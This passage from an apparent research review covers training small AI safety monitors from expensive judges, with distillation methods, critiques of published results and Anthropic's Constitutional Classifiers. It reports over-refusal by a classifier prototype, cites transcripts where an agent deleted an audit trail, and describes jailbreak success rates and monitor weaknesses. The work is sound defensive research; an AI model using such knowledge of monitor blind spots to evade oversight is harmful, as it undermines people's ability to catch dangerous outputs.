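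A fourth exchange, D = (0, 1), gives instructions for planting bulbs. The evaluator would put D close to C, but C and D differ in exactly the same way as A and B, so every Mahalanobis distance that puts A and B 3 apart also puts C and D 3 apart. The developer can solve this by adding a third feature, the product of the first two, which is 1 only for instructions about explosives. With M = diag(0.25, 0.25, 8.75), A and B are still 3 apart, while A and C are 0.5 apart, as are C and D. A neural network can learn such combinations by itself.

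No metric on the cheap features can separate exchanges whose cheap features are identical, such as the ten transcripts and the deleted audit trail. Suppose another reply also gives instructions for a bomb, but they cannot work. An expert might place it far from B, but both have features (1, 1), so the distance between them is zero for any M.

### Metric imitation

So far the evaluator has supplied distances one pair at a time. Dai, Kroeger and colleagues (2015), in *Metric Imitation by Manifold Transfer for Efficient Vision Applications*, compute distances from expensive features instead. Their method, *metric imitation*, needs no labels, only a set of examples with both expensive features x* and cheap features x. For a safety monitor, x* might be a judge's answers to 20 questions about an exchange, and x might be a text embedding.

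The method has three steps.

1. Describe the neighbourhood of each example in the expensive features. Metric imitation takes its inspiration from an older technique, locally linear embedding, which finds the weights wᵢⱼ that best rebuild each example from its neighbours: xᵢ* ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ*, where the weights for each example add up to 1. An exchange halfway between two neighbours gets a weight of ½ for each.
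2. Carry this structure over to the cheap features, on the assumption that the same weights should also rebuild each example there.
3. Learn a mapping U of the cheap features that makes this as nearly true as possible, by minimizing Σᵢ ‖Uᵀxᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼUᵀxⱼ‖².

The last step needs a constraint on the scale of the mapped features, since otherwise U = 0 would solve it perfectly but be useless. *Transfer Metric Learning* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for carrying distances from one kind of data to another, notes that the step reduces to a generalized eigenvector problem. This makes it much more efficient than an earlier method that repeats a computationally intensive matrix decomposition at every iteration.

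Doubling or rotating all the expensive features doesn't change the neighbourhood weights. Metric imitation therefore preserves which examples lie between which others, but not the exact distances. A developer who needs those distances has to fit them directly.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on images, where, as their project page puts it, "CNN features teach LBP and GIST". CNN features come from a large neural network, while LBP and GIST are simple descriptors of texture and scene layout that a computer can calculate quickly. Using three kinds of expensive features and three kinds of cheap ones, they tested the learned metrics on grouping images, finding images of the same category and finding images of the same object. In a fourth task, sharpening low-resolution images, the privileged information was the high-resolution versions of small patches. They report good metrics without the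 cost of labelling, and the best published results at the time on the sharpening task. All four tasks depend mainly on finding the right neighbours, whereas a monitor must also produce a verdict.

The method assumes that distances between the expensive evaluator's features are worth copying. This is plausible for the evaluator's answers to well-chosen questions, but less safe for an embedding of its written reasoning. In an embedding, "the reply names a real target" and "the reply names no real target" may be close together because they share most of their words.

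The size of M is another difficulty. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, M has 500,500 distinct entries, and Luo and colleagues warn that so many parameters can lead to overfitting. If U has only 50 columns, the student has 50,000 numbers to estimate. Each mapped exchange is then a list of 50 numbers, which also makes comparisons faster.

A developer with a few expert labels can combine them with unlabelled data. Luo and colleagues describe one approach, in which the developer first learns a set of mappings from the expensive features, then trains the cheap metric to fit the labels and agree with those mappings on unlabelled examples. The rationale for such transfer in *Transferring Knowledge Fragments for Learning Distance Metric from A Heterogeneous Domain* (2019) is the same as for metric imitation: an expensive feature can guide the learning of a better representation for a cheap one.

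A linear mapping helps a linear probe little, because the probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum of the mapped features is also a weighted sum of the original ones. The mapping can still affect which rule training selects if the training objective penalizes large weights. It matters more for methods that compare cases directly, such as clustering or looking up the most similar past incident.

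### Positions, distances and rankings

Deep learning replaces the linear mapping with a network. The teacher is a large network g that turns each example into an embedding, and the student is a small network f. The developer must choose which property of the teacher's embedding the student should copy.

The simplest choice is to match each example's position, with the loss ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. The second is to match the distance between each pair, with the loss |dₛ − dₜ|, where dₛ and dₜ are the distances in the student's and the teacher's embeddings. The third is to match the order of the distances. *DarkRank* (2017) trains the student to reproduce the teacher's ranking of examples by their closeness to a given example. In the paper's illustration, the 0s look more like a handwritten 6 than the other wrong digits do. A ranking can capture this difference, which is lost when labels mark pairs only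 as similar or dissimilar.

*Triplet loss* is an older method that uses labels and needs no teacher. For an example, a second from the same class and a third from a different class, the loss is max(0, d₊ − d₋ + m), where d₊ is the distance from the first example to the second, d₋ is the distance from the first to the third, and m is a required margin. A developer could also use an evaluator to decide which of two examples should be closer to the first.

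Rankings and triplets discard the size of the differences. If a student puts A and C at distance 1, and A and B at distance 2, it matches the evaluator's ranking, and its triplet loss with a margin of 1 is zero. But its distances are off by 0.5 and 1, and only a loss on distances would correct them.

*Learning Metrics from Teachers* (Yu, Yazici and colleagues, 2019) compared positions, distances and rankings on photographs of birds and cars. Yu and colleagues trained on half the bird species and car models and tested on the other half. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in the embedding belonged to the same species or model. They added their own two teacher losses, on positions and distances, to a triplet loss on the labels.

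| | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 51.7 | 46.7 |
| Student copying positions | 54.9 | 70.6 |
| Student copying rankings (*DarkRank*) | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Student copying distances | 58.0 | 76.6 |
| Teacher | 58.9 | 74.8 |

Yu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of matching distances rather than positions with a student whose embedding is identical to the teacher's but shifted sideways. The shift doesn't change the distances between examples, so the loss on distances is zero, but the loss on positions penalizes it. Matching positions and matching distances worked equally well on a third image set, of products sold online.

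Copying the teacher's distances also produced a large gain for a very small student. The student had about 300,000 parameters, 160 times fewer than the teacher, and its score on the birds rose from 27.5% to 44.6%.

In another experiment, teacher and student had the same architecture, but the student saw only images shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. Copying the teacher's distances raised the student from 37.5% to 58.9% on the cars, where the teacher reached 71.0%, but only from 44.4% to 46.2% on the birds, where the teacher reached 53.7%. This closed 64% of the gap to the teacher on the cars and 19% on the birds, so the benefit of a better-informed teacher is hard to predict even for two similar tasks.

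Copying distances doesn't always work better than copying positions. Budnik and Avrithis (2020), in *Asymmetric metric learning for knowledge transfer*, trained students to find photographs of the same landmark. Copying positions worked best, followed by copying distances and angles, then copying rankings. On one test of Oxford landmarks, students scored 59.8 with positions, 56.1 with distances and angles, and 48.3 with rankings. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the results the correct images appear. The teacher scored 65.4, and a student that learned from labels alone scored 56.1, so copying rankings was worse than having no teacher. The two papers use different tasks and measures of similarity, and there isn't much reason in either to assume that one of these losses will be best for safety data.

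Copying positions lets a small model's embeddings be compared directly with a large model's. Suppose a company stores past incidents as embeddings from a large model and wants a small model to compare new exchanges with them. Both models must then use the same coordinates. Copying distances doesn't ensure this, because rotating all the embeddings leaves the distances between them unchanged. Budnik and Avrithis tested this arrangement by representing the stored images with the teacher and each query with the student. On the same Oxford test, the student that had copied positions scored 49.2. The other students were useless for this purpose, with the one that had copied distances and angles scoring 1.6 and the one that had copied rankings scoring 1.3.

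Budnik and Avrithis's own method, *asymmetric metric learning*, uses both the teacher's embeddings and labels. The student embeds one example and the teacher embeds the examples it is compared with. Training then moves the student's embedding towards those of examples with the same label and away from the others. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's embedding of the first example, its score rose to 63.2 in tests where it embedded both the queries and the stored images. A somewhat larger student reached 66.8, slightly better than the teacher.

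Labels in such methods still indicate only whether two examples belong together. *Embedding Transfer With Label Relaxation for Improved Metric Learning* (2021) replaces them with the teacher's graded similarity, which controls how strongly the loss pulls a pair together or pushes it apart. The similarities act as soft labels for pairs, and using them substantially improved image retrieval.

### Similarity in safety classifiers

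Little safety research from 2025 and 2026 trains monitors on similarity. The few classifiers trained this way mostly use pairs derived from labels, and none of the work described below fits a monitor to an expensive evaluator's graded distances.

*RerouteGuard* (2026), a guardrail against attacks on the software that routes requests between language models, is a typical case. It trains an encoder to put examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. A second component makes a yes-or-no classification for each pair of embeddings, and misclassified pairs from different classes get extra weight. Because class determines which examples belong together, the method cannot learn that two attacks are more like each other than like a third.

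*UniGuard* (2026) preserves more structure. It trains a guardrail on several views of each safety case, using a loss that brings views of the same case together and keeps separate cases apart. In its tests, a triplet loss did well on one benchmark but was less robust on two others. *UniGuard* suggests that triplets provide too sparse a signal, since each one compares an example with only two others, while its own loss compares it with many at once. Representing all safe cases by one typical point and all unsafe cases by another was too coarse, which the paper attributes to the variety of policies, harms and tools among unsafe cases. This result supports the idea that a monitor benefits from structure within a class, although the structure here comes from knowing which views belong to the same case, not from an evaluator's judgement of how similar two cases are.

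*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) instead uses triplets to change the language model itself, so that harmful and benign prompts produce clearly separated activations. Its loss compares examples with the average harmful representation, which again leaves out differences between types of harm.

Researchers collect pairwise judgements about harm but use them for measurement. *HarmProfile* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini decide which of two replies to harmful requests provides more actionable dangerous information. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, uses comparisons to check severity scores from two language models. Three people compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels, and their majority verdict agreed with the scores on 93.3% of the pairs. GPT-5.2 judged all such pairs and agreed with the scores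 on 84%.

A distance can't represent which of two exchanges is worse, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. To train a monitor on these comparisons, a developer would instead fit a score s to each exchange, for instance by setting the probability that i is worse than j to σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ is the logistic function. Such a score is useful for ordering cases by severity, but unlike a distance, it can't distinguish between equally severe harms that call for different responses.

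### Similarity targets compared with labels

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish between more and less harmful exchanges. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers with attention to users' intentions, collected human judgements on a four-point scale from safe to harmful, then reduced them to two classes for training. The student could no longer learn that one harmful request was worse than another. The paper justifies this choice by the pattern of agreement between its annotators. Even the two-class labels were unstable, since new annotators gave 27.5% of prompts a different label from the one in the original dataset. If an evaluator's finer distinctions are mostly noise, a student shouldn't be expected to learn anything useful by imitating them.

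Like soft labels, similarity targets can come from unlabelled exchanges. Yu and colleagues tested the idea on bird images. They trained a teacher on half of the images with their labels, then trained a student on the other half using only the teacher's distances. The student found a correct nearest neighbour 55.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a student trained directly on the labelled half. The method still needed labels to train the teacher, but it extended their benefit to new, unlabelled images.

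The number of evaluator calls needed for the targets depends on how the evaluator produces them. If it records features for each exchange, a computer can calculate the distance between every pair, so 1,000 evaluations yield 499,500 distances. These distances all derive from the same 1,000 evaluations, so they are not independent evidence. If a judge instead has to read two exchanges together and rate their similarity, each distance requires its own call, and covering every pair would take 499,500 calls.

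A distance alone isn't enough to decide what to flag. Under the metric diag(0.25, 9), a new exchange with features (0.9, 0.8) is 0.6 from B and 2.4 from both A and C. It most resembles B, the bomb instructions, but the metric doesn't encode whether B is harmful. Before the monitor can flag the new exchange, someone has to label B as harmful and decide whether 0.6 is close enough.

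## Is it the privileged information that helps?

A model trained with privileged information often differs from the baseline it is compared with in other ways too. It may have had more training, a different architecture or more carefully tuned settings, and any of these can produce a gain that is wrongly credited to the teacher. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported benefit remains after controlling for these differences.

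### Four security detectors

The favourable evidence closest to safety monitoring comes from computer security. *Detection under Privileged Information* tested knowledge transfer, SVM+ and distillation on four systems:

- A detector of *fast-flux* networks, which hide a malicious server behind rapidly changing internet addresses. Its x* consisted of eleven features that take minutes or hours to obtain, such as domain ownership records.
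- A detector of traffic from the Zeus botnet. Its x* included port numbers and packet timing, which are easy to collect but also easy for an attacker to fake.
- A classifier that sorts malware into nine families by the raw bytes of the file. Its x* came from the disassembled code.
- A face recognition system that works from whole photographs. Its x* was the same photographs, cropped and aligned.

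The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly in the first three. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| | Fast-flux | Botnet traffic | Malware families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ordinary features | 96.5 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| SVM, ordinary features | 95.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Random forest, knowledge transfer | 98.6 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| SVM, knowledge transfer | 96.7 | 92.6 | 83.5 |
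| SVM+ | 97.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Neural network, distillation | 97.5 | 95.7 | 92.6 |
| Random forest, all features in use | 99.0 | 98.7 | 96.6 |

Knowledge transfer did best on fast-flux networks. The random forest's accuracy was 96.5% without x* and 99% with all the features, and knowledge transfer closed most of that gap. It also raised precision from 98.7% to 99.3% and recall from 96.8% to 98.7%. However, the gain in accuracy was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.6 points for the forest without x*.

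The same method failed on the malware families. Neither way of predicting the privileged features from the ordinary ones worked well, and the SVM's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Bad predictions like these can make a monitor perform worse than one trained without a teacher.

The headline gains are hard to reconcile with the tables. The paper claims relative gains of 7.7% in accuracy, 5.3% in precision and 3.4% in recall for fast-flux networks. The precision and recall gains come, to within rounding, from comparing the random forest with transfer to the SVM without it. They are 0.6% and 2.0% when the baseline is the random forest without transfer. The 7.7% doesn't follow from the average accuracies, since a rise from 95% to 98.6% is a relative gain of 3.8%. The abstract also describes 7.7% as a reduction in detection error, but the random forest's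 error fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, a 60% reduction.

For face recognition, the claimed 16.9% is likewise a relative gain in accuracy. The student's accuracy rose 11.2 points from 66.5%, which cut its error by a third. That gain came from the best of several settings for the temperature and imitation weight, and the average gain at that temperature was 6.6 points.

Face recognition is still the cleanest distillation result, because the teacher, student and baseline were all the same kind of network. In the other three tests, the paper compares a distilled neural network with random forests and SVMs, and reports no neural network trained without x*. Comparing SVM+ with the SVM is closer to like for like, and SVM+ did better on all three tests by 2.3 to 4.8 points, but it has two kernels and twice as many settings to tune.

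Harmful cases were far more common in these datasets than in a language model's traffic. The larger class made up 68% of the fast-flux data, so at least 32% of those cases were malicious. In the traffic data, 173 samples (10%) were botnet traffic and 1,553 were ordinary traffic.

The traffic detector's precision and recall probably measure how well it recognized ordinary traffic, not attacks. The paper treats intrusions as the positive class, but the distilled detector's accuracy of 95.7%, precision of 96.1% and recall of 99.3% are consistent only if about 90% of the test cases were positive, and ordinary traffic made up 90% of the data. If so, the distilled detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary samples and caught about 64% of the botnet's, while the random forest without privileged information wrongly flagged 4.7% and caught about 77%. Distillation would then have raised accuracy by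 reducing false alarms, and these figures aren't enough to tell which detector would catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### Gains that disappear

Provodin and colleagues reran experiments from the papers that introduced generalized distillation and TRAM, with more data, longer training or a dummy in place of the privileged information x*. Its benefit disappeared in almost every case.

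The table gives further results for two of the artificial problems on which distillation had helped greatly. In one, the teacher was given each example's true distance from the boundary, and in the other it was given only the three features that mattered. The figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly.

| Training examples | True distance: student alone | True distance: distilled | Relevant features: student alone | Relevant features: distilled |
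|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87 | 95 | 84 | 96 |
| 500 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| 5,000 | not tested | not tested | 97 | 97 |

Provodin and colleagues take this as evidence that privileged information helps only when the training set is small. They add that both teachers had nearly perfect information about the boundary, much like the oracle that knows every slack, and that a teacher is unlikely to have such information in practice. The table also supports a more favourable reading, since in the first problem, training on 200 examples with a teacher worked about as well as training on 2,000 without one. That would help a developer who has only 200 expert verdicts, if a real evaluator's descriptions were anywhere near as good as these teachers' information.

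Training time also explains a result from Lopez-Paz and colleagues on handwritten digits. They gave the teacher images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student the same images reduced to 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training examples, distillation improved the student. That experiment stopped after 50 passes through the data, and Provodin and colleagues found that the advantage quickly vanished when all the models trained for longer. Stopping both students at 50 passes is also an unequal comparison, because the distilled student depends on a teacher that has already had 50 passes of its own.

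In one test on a robot arm, the student had to predict the forces at seven joints from 21 measurements. The original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the student's targets towards zero. Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero, and the student did just as well. The gain therefore came from shrinking the targets, not from the teacher's privileged information.

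Provodin and colleagues used a similar dummy to test TRAM on Collier and colleagues' sine curve. They gave the privileged head a vector of zeros instead of the indicator of random values and got the same result, so the extra head must have helped by changing how the network trained. A model without the extra head reached the same performance after more passes through the data.

Provodin and colleagues offer another explanation for TRAM's failure to help smaller networks. They suspect that the full-size network hadn't finished training, so an architecture that learns faster had an advantage at that size.

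Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) raised the same objection to SVM+ much earlier, asking in the title of a paper on its practical problems whether it is really privileged information that helps. According to Provodin and colleagues, those experiments found that SVM+ with randomly generated features as x* gave results identical to those of an ordinary SVM. This result alone shows only that random features did no harm. It counts against SVM+ if genuine privileged features do no better.

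Artificial data and deliberately shrunken images might not be representative, so Provodin and colleagues also tried four real datasets. The first task was to predict whether a visitor to an online shop would buy an item, and x* recorded whether the visitor later clicked on it or put it in the basket. In the heart disease dataset, the ordinary features were medical and x* was social and demographic, such as age and income. In the other two, they set aside some of the original features as x*. The shop and heart disease results are AUROC scores, converted from a rescaled version, and the others are accuracies.

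| | No privileged information | TRAM | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| Heart disease | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.837 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The teacher was better every time, so x* was useful, but neither method improved the student. Distillation gave slightly better probabilities on three of the datasets, as measured by cross-entropy, but the differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

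But the null results come from large datasets. The asteroid data have about 90,000 examples and the smoking and drinking data about 900,000, and 70% of each went into training. In Vapnik and Izmailov's theory, privileged information speeds up learning, so the theory would predict little or no gain with this many labels. Provodin and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on real data with only a few hundred examples, where a benefit would be more likely.

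### When a better-informed teacher teaches worse

An obvious response to these failures would be to give the teacher more information. There are several reasons to doubt that it would work.

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, study a simple way of using x*. The student picks a rule h(x) and a second rule φ(x*), which marks training examples to ignore, to minimize the number of examples that h gets wrong or φ ignores. A developer could use this to ignore labels from reviewers whose records suggest carelessness. Sharoni and Sabato show that worst-case guarantees for this method can't beat those for ordinary training unless the set of rules for φ is at most about as complex as the set for h. They also disprove an earlier claim that the VC dimension of the combined problem is exactly the sum of the two sets' dimensions, by constructing two sets of dimension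 d whose combination has dimension 3d.

If φ can pick from a very rich set of rules, the student needs many examples to learn which ones to ignore, and so faces a second learning problem as hard as the first. For a monitor, this favours a short list of answers from the evaluator over its full written reasoning or raw server logs. The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so a rich description may still help on a particular task.

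Distillation can have a similar cost even in a very simple model. Suppose y is a weighted sum of d ordinary features and d* privileged features, plus noise with variance σ², and all the features are independent with variance 1. Let v be the weights on the privileged features. Provodin and colleagues compare how far the student's estimated weights on the ordinary features are from the true ones. The expected squared error is

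d(σ² + ‖v‖²) / (n − d − 1) without a teacher,

and, leaving out a small term,

dσ² / (n − d − d* − 1) + d‖v‖² / (n − d − 1) with distillation.

The second expression is larger because the teacher has to estimate d* extra weights and passes on its errors. With 200 examples, 50 ordinary features, 20 privileged ones and σ² = ‖v‖² = 1, the errors are 0.67 and 0.72. This analysis adapts one by Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), who proved a benefit in the same model. In their version, the teacher also labelled extra unlabelled examples, and Provodin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to those examples.

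Yang and colleagues also warn about very predictive features. According to the summary by Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, stronger privileged features do not necessarily produce better students.

In the earlier example of ten identical transcripts, three end with a deleted audit trail. A teacher with access to the server logs assigns those three a probability of 1 and the other seven a probability of 0. These soft labels are the same as the original labels, so distillation adds nothing. A teacher without the logs that has learned from many similar cases assigns all ten a probability of 0.3, which is exactly what the student should predict. The less accurate teacher is more useful here because its predictions don't depend on information the student lacks.

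A related problem occurs when a language model teaches itself. The teacher is the same model as the student but has extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of such methods for mathematical reasoning, reports that privileged text lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. Because the teacher already knows the answer, it stops hesitating and checking alternatives, and the student learns to skip these steps even though it still needs them. The same information helped models trained only to follow instructions.

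The form of the information mattered as well. In one comparison that Robert and Qader describe, a strong model taught a weaker one. Students scored 63.0 on a set of exam questions without privileged text, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have in use. This is a useful rule of thumb but a strict one, because a student can learn the average of something it can't reconstruct, as the score of 0.3 shows. Most of the studies they review are also recent preprints on small models from a single family.

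### Potential and realization

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that many experiments conflate. The *potential* of privileged information is how much it would help if the model could keep using it, and its *realization* is how much of that benefit remains without x*. In the shop data, clicks had a large potential, raising AUROC from 0.816 to 0.866, but neither TRAM nor distillation realized any of it.

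They measure potential with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a weighted mixture of rules. The learner assigns prior weights π to the rules before seeing any data and new weights ρ afterwards. With probability at least 1 − ε, the mixture's average error on new cases is below an increasing function of

average training error + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε)) / λ.

KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the weights have moved from the prior, and λ controls how strongly the training data can move them. The bound is tightest when each rule h has a weight proportional to its prior weight times e^(−λr(h)), where r(h) is its training error. For this choice, the bound depends on the data only through a single number:

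Z = the average of e^(−λr(h)) over the prior.

Z is large if rules that were plausible beforehand also fit the training data. Bokov and colleagues calculate Z for rules that use only x, and Z* for rules that use both x and x*. Their measure of potential, log Z* − log Z, is positive exactly when keeping x* would give a tighter bound.

Suppose two rules have equal prior weight and λ is 10. Without x*, they misclassify 30% and 40% of the training examples. With x*, the first rule's error rate falls to 10% and the second's stays at 40%. Then log Z is −3.38, log Z* is −1.64, and the potential is 1.74. A developer can calculate the potential from training data alone, before choosing a method for transferring the information.

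To study realization, Bokov and colleagues add a *deployment map*, which turns each rule that uses x* into one that doesn't, for instance by averaging over the values x* might take. They then give a condition for the converted mixture to have a tighter bound than a mixture trained without x*: the potential must exceed λ times the rise in training error that the conversion causes. In the example, if the first rule returns to an error of 30%, the mixture's training error rises by 0.19. The threshold is then 1.9, so the potential of 1.74 is too low to meet the condition.

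No other example could satisfy the condition either. The paper's own lemma shows that the mixture trained without x* has the tightest bound of all mixtures of rules that use only x. The converted mixture is one of these, so its bound cannot be tighter. A developer who wants to know about realization therefore still has to test the finished student on new cases.

The experiments are encouraging but very small. In one, a model had to estimate two overlapping clusters from eight points, and x* identified the cluster that each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the improvement on test data. Its sign didn't help predict the improvement, because the joint probability of a point and its cluster can't exceed the probability of the point alone, so the measure could never be positive in this test. In the other experiment, 50 points lay around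 a circular boundary, labels near the boundary were unreliable, and x* was a noisy reading of each point's distance from it. As the reading became noisier, the measure and the gain in accuracy both shrank to zero.

Both experiments used a loss to which the bounds don't strictly apply. The model also had the same parameters with and without x* in both, so removing x* lost nothing, and neither experiment tested the harder half of the question. Z may also be difficult to calculate for large models.

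### Which side has the better case

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they seem to. Distillation helped with 400 photographs of faces and with 200 artificial examples, but made no difference with tens or hundreds of thousands of real examples. It helped most when the student could work out the teacher's advantage from its own input, for example when cropping a photograph reveals which part matters. This is roughly what the theory predicts. The null results do refute the stronger claim that any informative x* will improve any student, and the dummy tests show that some published gains had causes other than the privileged information.

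It is unclear which of these situations applies to a safety monitor. A training set of 100,000 exchanges is large for this literature, but if 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, it contains only about ten harmful ones. The student must learn what harm looks like from those ten, while the smallest distillation test above had 200 training examples. Privileged information might therefore help more here than the large-data results suggest. However, none of these studies tested it on rare harms, and the precision and recall reported for the one security dataset with a clear minority of attacks may be for the wrong class.

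### Controls for a fair test

The most basic control is to replace x* with something uninformative and retrain. Using a constant, such as a vector of zeros, tests whether the gain comes from the architecture or the training procedure. Shuffling x* among the training examples is a stronger test, because the privileged features keep their realistic values but no longer match their exchanges. A developer can also shuffle only among exchanges with the same label. The evaluator's shuffled notes then still indicate whether an exchange was harmful, so any remaining advantage of the real notes must come from details of the individual case.

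Robert and Qader also ask for a comparison with null or random privileged information. Their review contains a good reason for it, which is that even a random training signal can raise reasoning-test scores in the widely used Qwen models, though not in Llama or OLMo models.

The baseline should also get as much training as the method, counting the time spent on training the teacher and on tuning, and both models should train until they stop improving. If the method gives some examples more weight in the student's training, the total weight should be the same in the baseline. Li and colleagues, who use privileged hints to weight each step of an agent's work, define such a control by spreading the same total weight evenly over all the steps. If the teacher labels additional traffic, a teacher without x* should label the same traffic, so that the benefit of extra examples isn't mistaken for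 the benefit of extra information.

The last control is to spend the money on more labels instead. In the artificial problem with true distances, a student with 200 described examples scored 95%, while one trained on labels alone needed between 1,000 and 2,000 examples to match it. Descriptions of that quality would be worth buying if each cost less than about four extra labels, and possibly if each cost as much as nine. Descriptions compare better when harms are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer sampling traffic at random has to read about 10,000 exchanges to find one more harmful example, so describing each known case in detail could be much cheaper than finding another. A study comparing descriptions with extra labels for rare harms would have to report recall on the harmful cases at a fixed false-positive rate, over several training runs.

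## How is an expensive judge distilled into a small text classifier?

The simplest way to distill a language-model judge into a small classifier has five steps:

1. Write a policy that defines what counts as harmful and what doesn't.
2. Collect exchanges, either by sampling real ones or by having a language model write them.
3. Have the judge label each exchange, with the policy in its prompt and room to reason.
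4. Remove or correct labels that look wrong.
5. Train a small model to predict the labels from the exchange alone.

Most privileged information enters at the third step. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a server. The judge may have the policy's rule on authorization, an earlier conversation in which the user claimed to own the server, its own reasoning about that claim, and a complaint that the real owner sent a week later. The student has only the exchange. It can in principle learn the rule and the judge's way of reasoning, but it has no access to the earlier conversation or the complaint.

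When a language model writes the exchanges, privileged information also enters at the second step. An instruction such as "write a reply that breaks the third rule" already determines the label, so the judge only has to check that the model followed the instruction.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers largely on exchanges written by language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the content policy a constitution. The version for chemical weapons has a list of harmful content, which covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most strictly controlled agents, and a list of harmless content, which includes ordinary chemistry and everyday tasks. The harmless list also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier learns this policy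 instead of a general idea of harm.

Anthropic had a model write queries for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. It had trained this model to be helpful but not to avoid harm. A prompted model removed refusals, since a polite refusal among the harmful replies would be mislabeled. Anthropic created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known *jailbreaks*, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards. These changes were meant to preserve each example's meaning, and therefore its label. Contractors supplied more harmless examples.

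Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on the results. The input classifier reads the user's prompt inside a template that summarizes the task, so it still has a short version of the policy when in use. The output classifier reads only the reply and gives a score at every token, which allows the system to stop a harmful reply midway. For a reply of T tokens with label y, its training minimizes

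λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

The next-token loss is the usual objective for language models and serves here to limit overfitting. The second term compares the prediction at every token with the label of the complete reply, using the cross-entropy ℓ. The prediction is

pₜ = (1 − ω) · (score at token t) + ω · (highest score so far),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The highest score matches how the system works, because it cannot resume a reply it has stopped. But with that score alone, only one token per prediction affects the training, which can make it unstable. In a test on 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks, the system failed to stop harmful information in time in 1.17% of cases.

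Missing context limited the output classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers.

Anthropic first tested a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical.

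For the improved version, Anthropic used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, added the list of harmless content, and increased the amount and variety of training data. In automated tests, these classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions.

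The refusal figure represents only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. It also applies to a policy limited to chemical weapons. Under the prototype's policy, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Nearly all the compute went on reading prompts. The average prompt in Anthropic's sample had 19,323 tokens and the average reply had 607, so the input classifier read about 97% of the text the two classifiers processed.

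Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly as a judge, with a plain prompt, with written reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these judges, caused fewer refusals and used less compute. A student classifier can outperform a judge because its labels come largely from the instructions used to write the training examples, not from the judge's verdicts.

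Including examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. Classifiers built from models that Anthropic had already trained to avoid harm performed worse than those built from a base model, probably because they still applied the standard of harm from that earlier training, for example by treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

The classifiers still had trouble with advanced science. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the necessary knowledge of chemistry.

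### Labels, probabilities or rationales

A developer can train the student on the judge's verdict, its probability or its written reasoning. The verdict, or hard label, is the simplest target, but it gives a borderline case the same weight as an obvious one.

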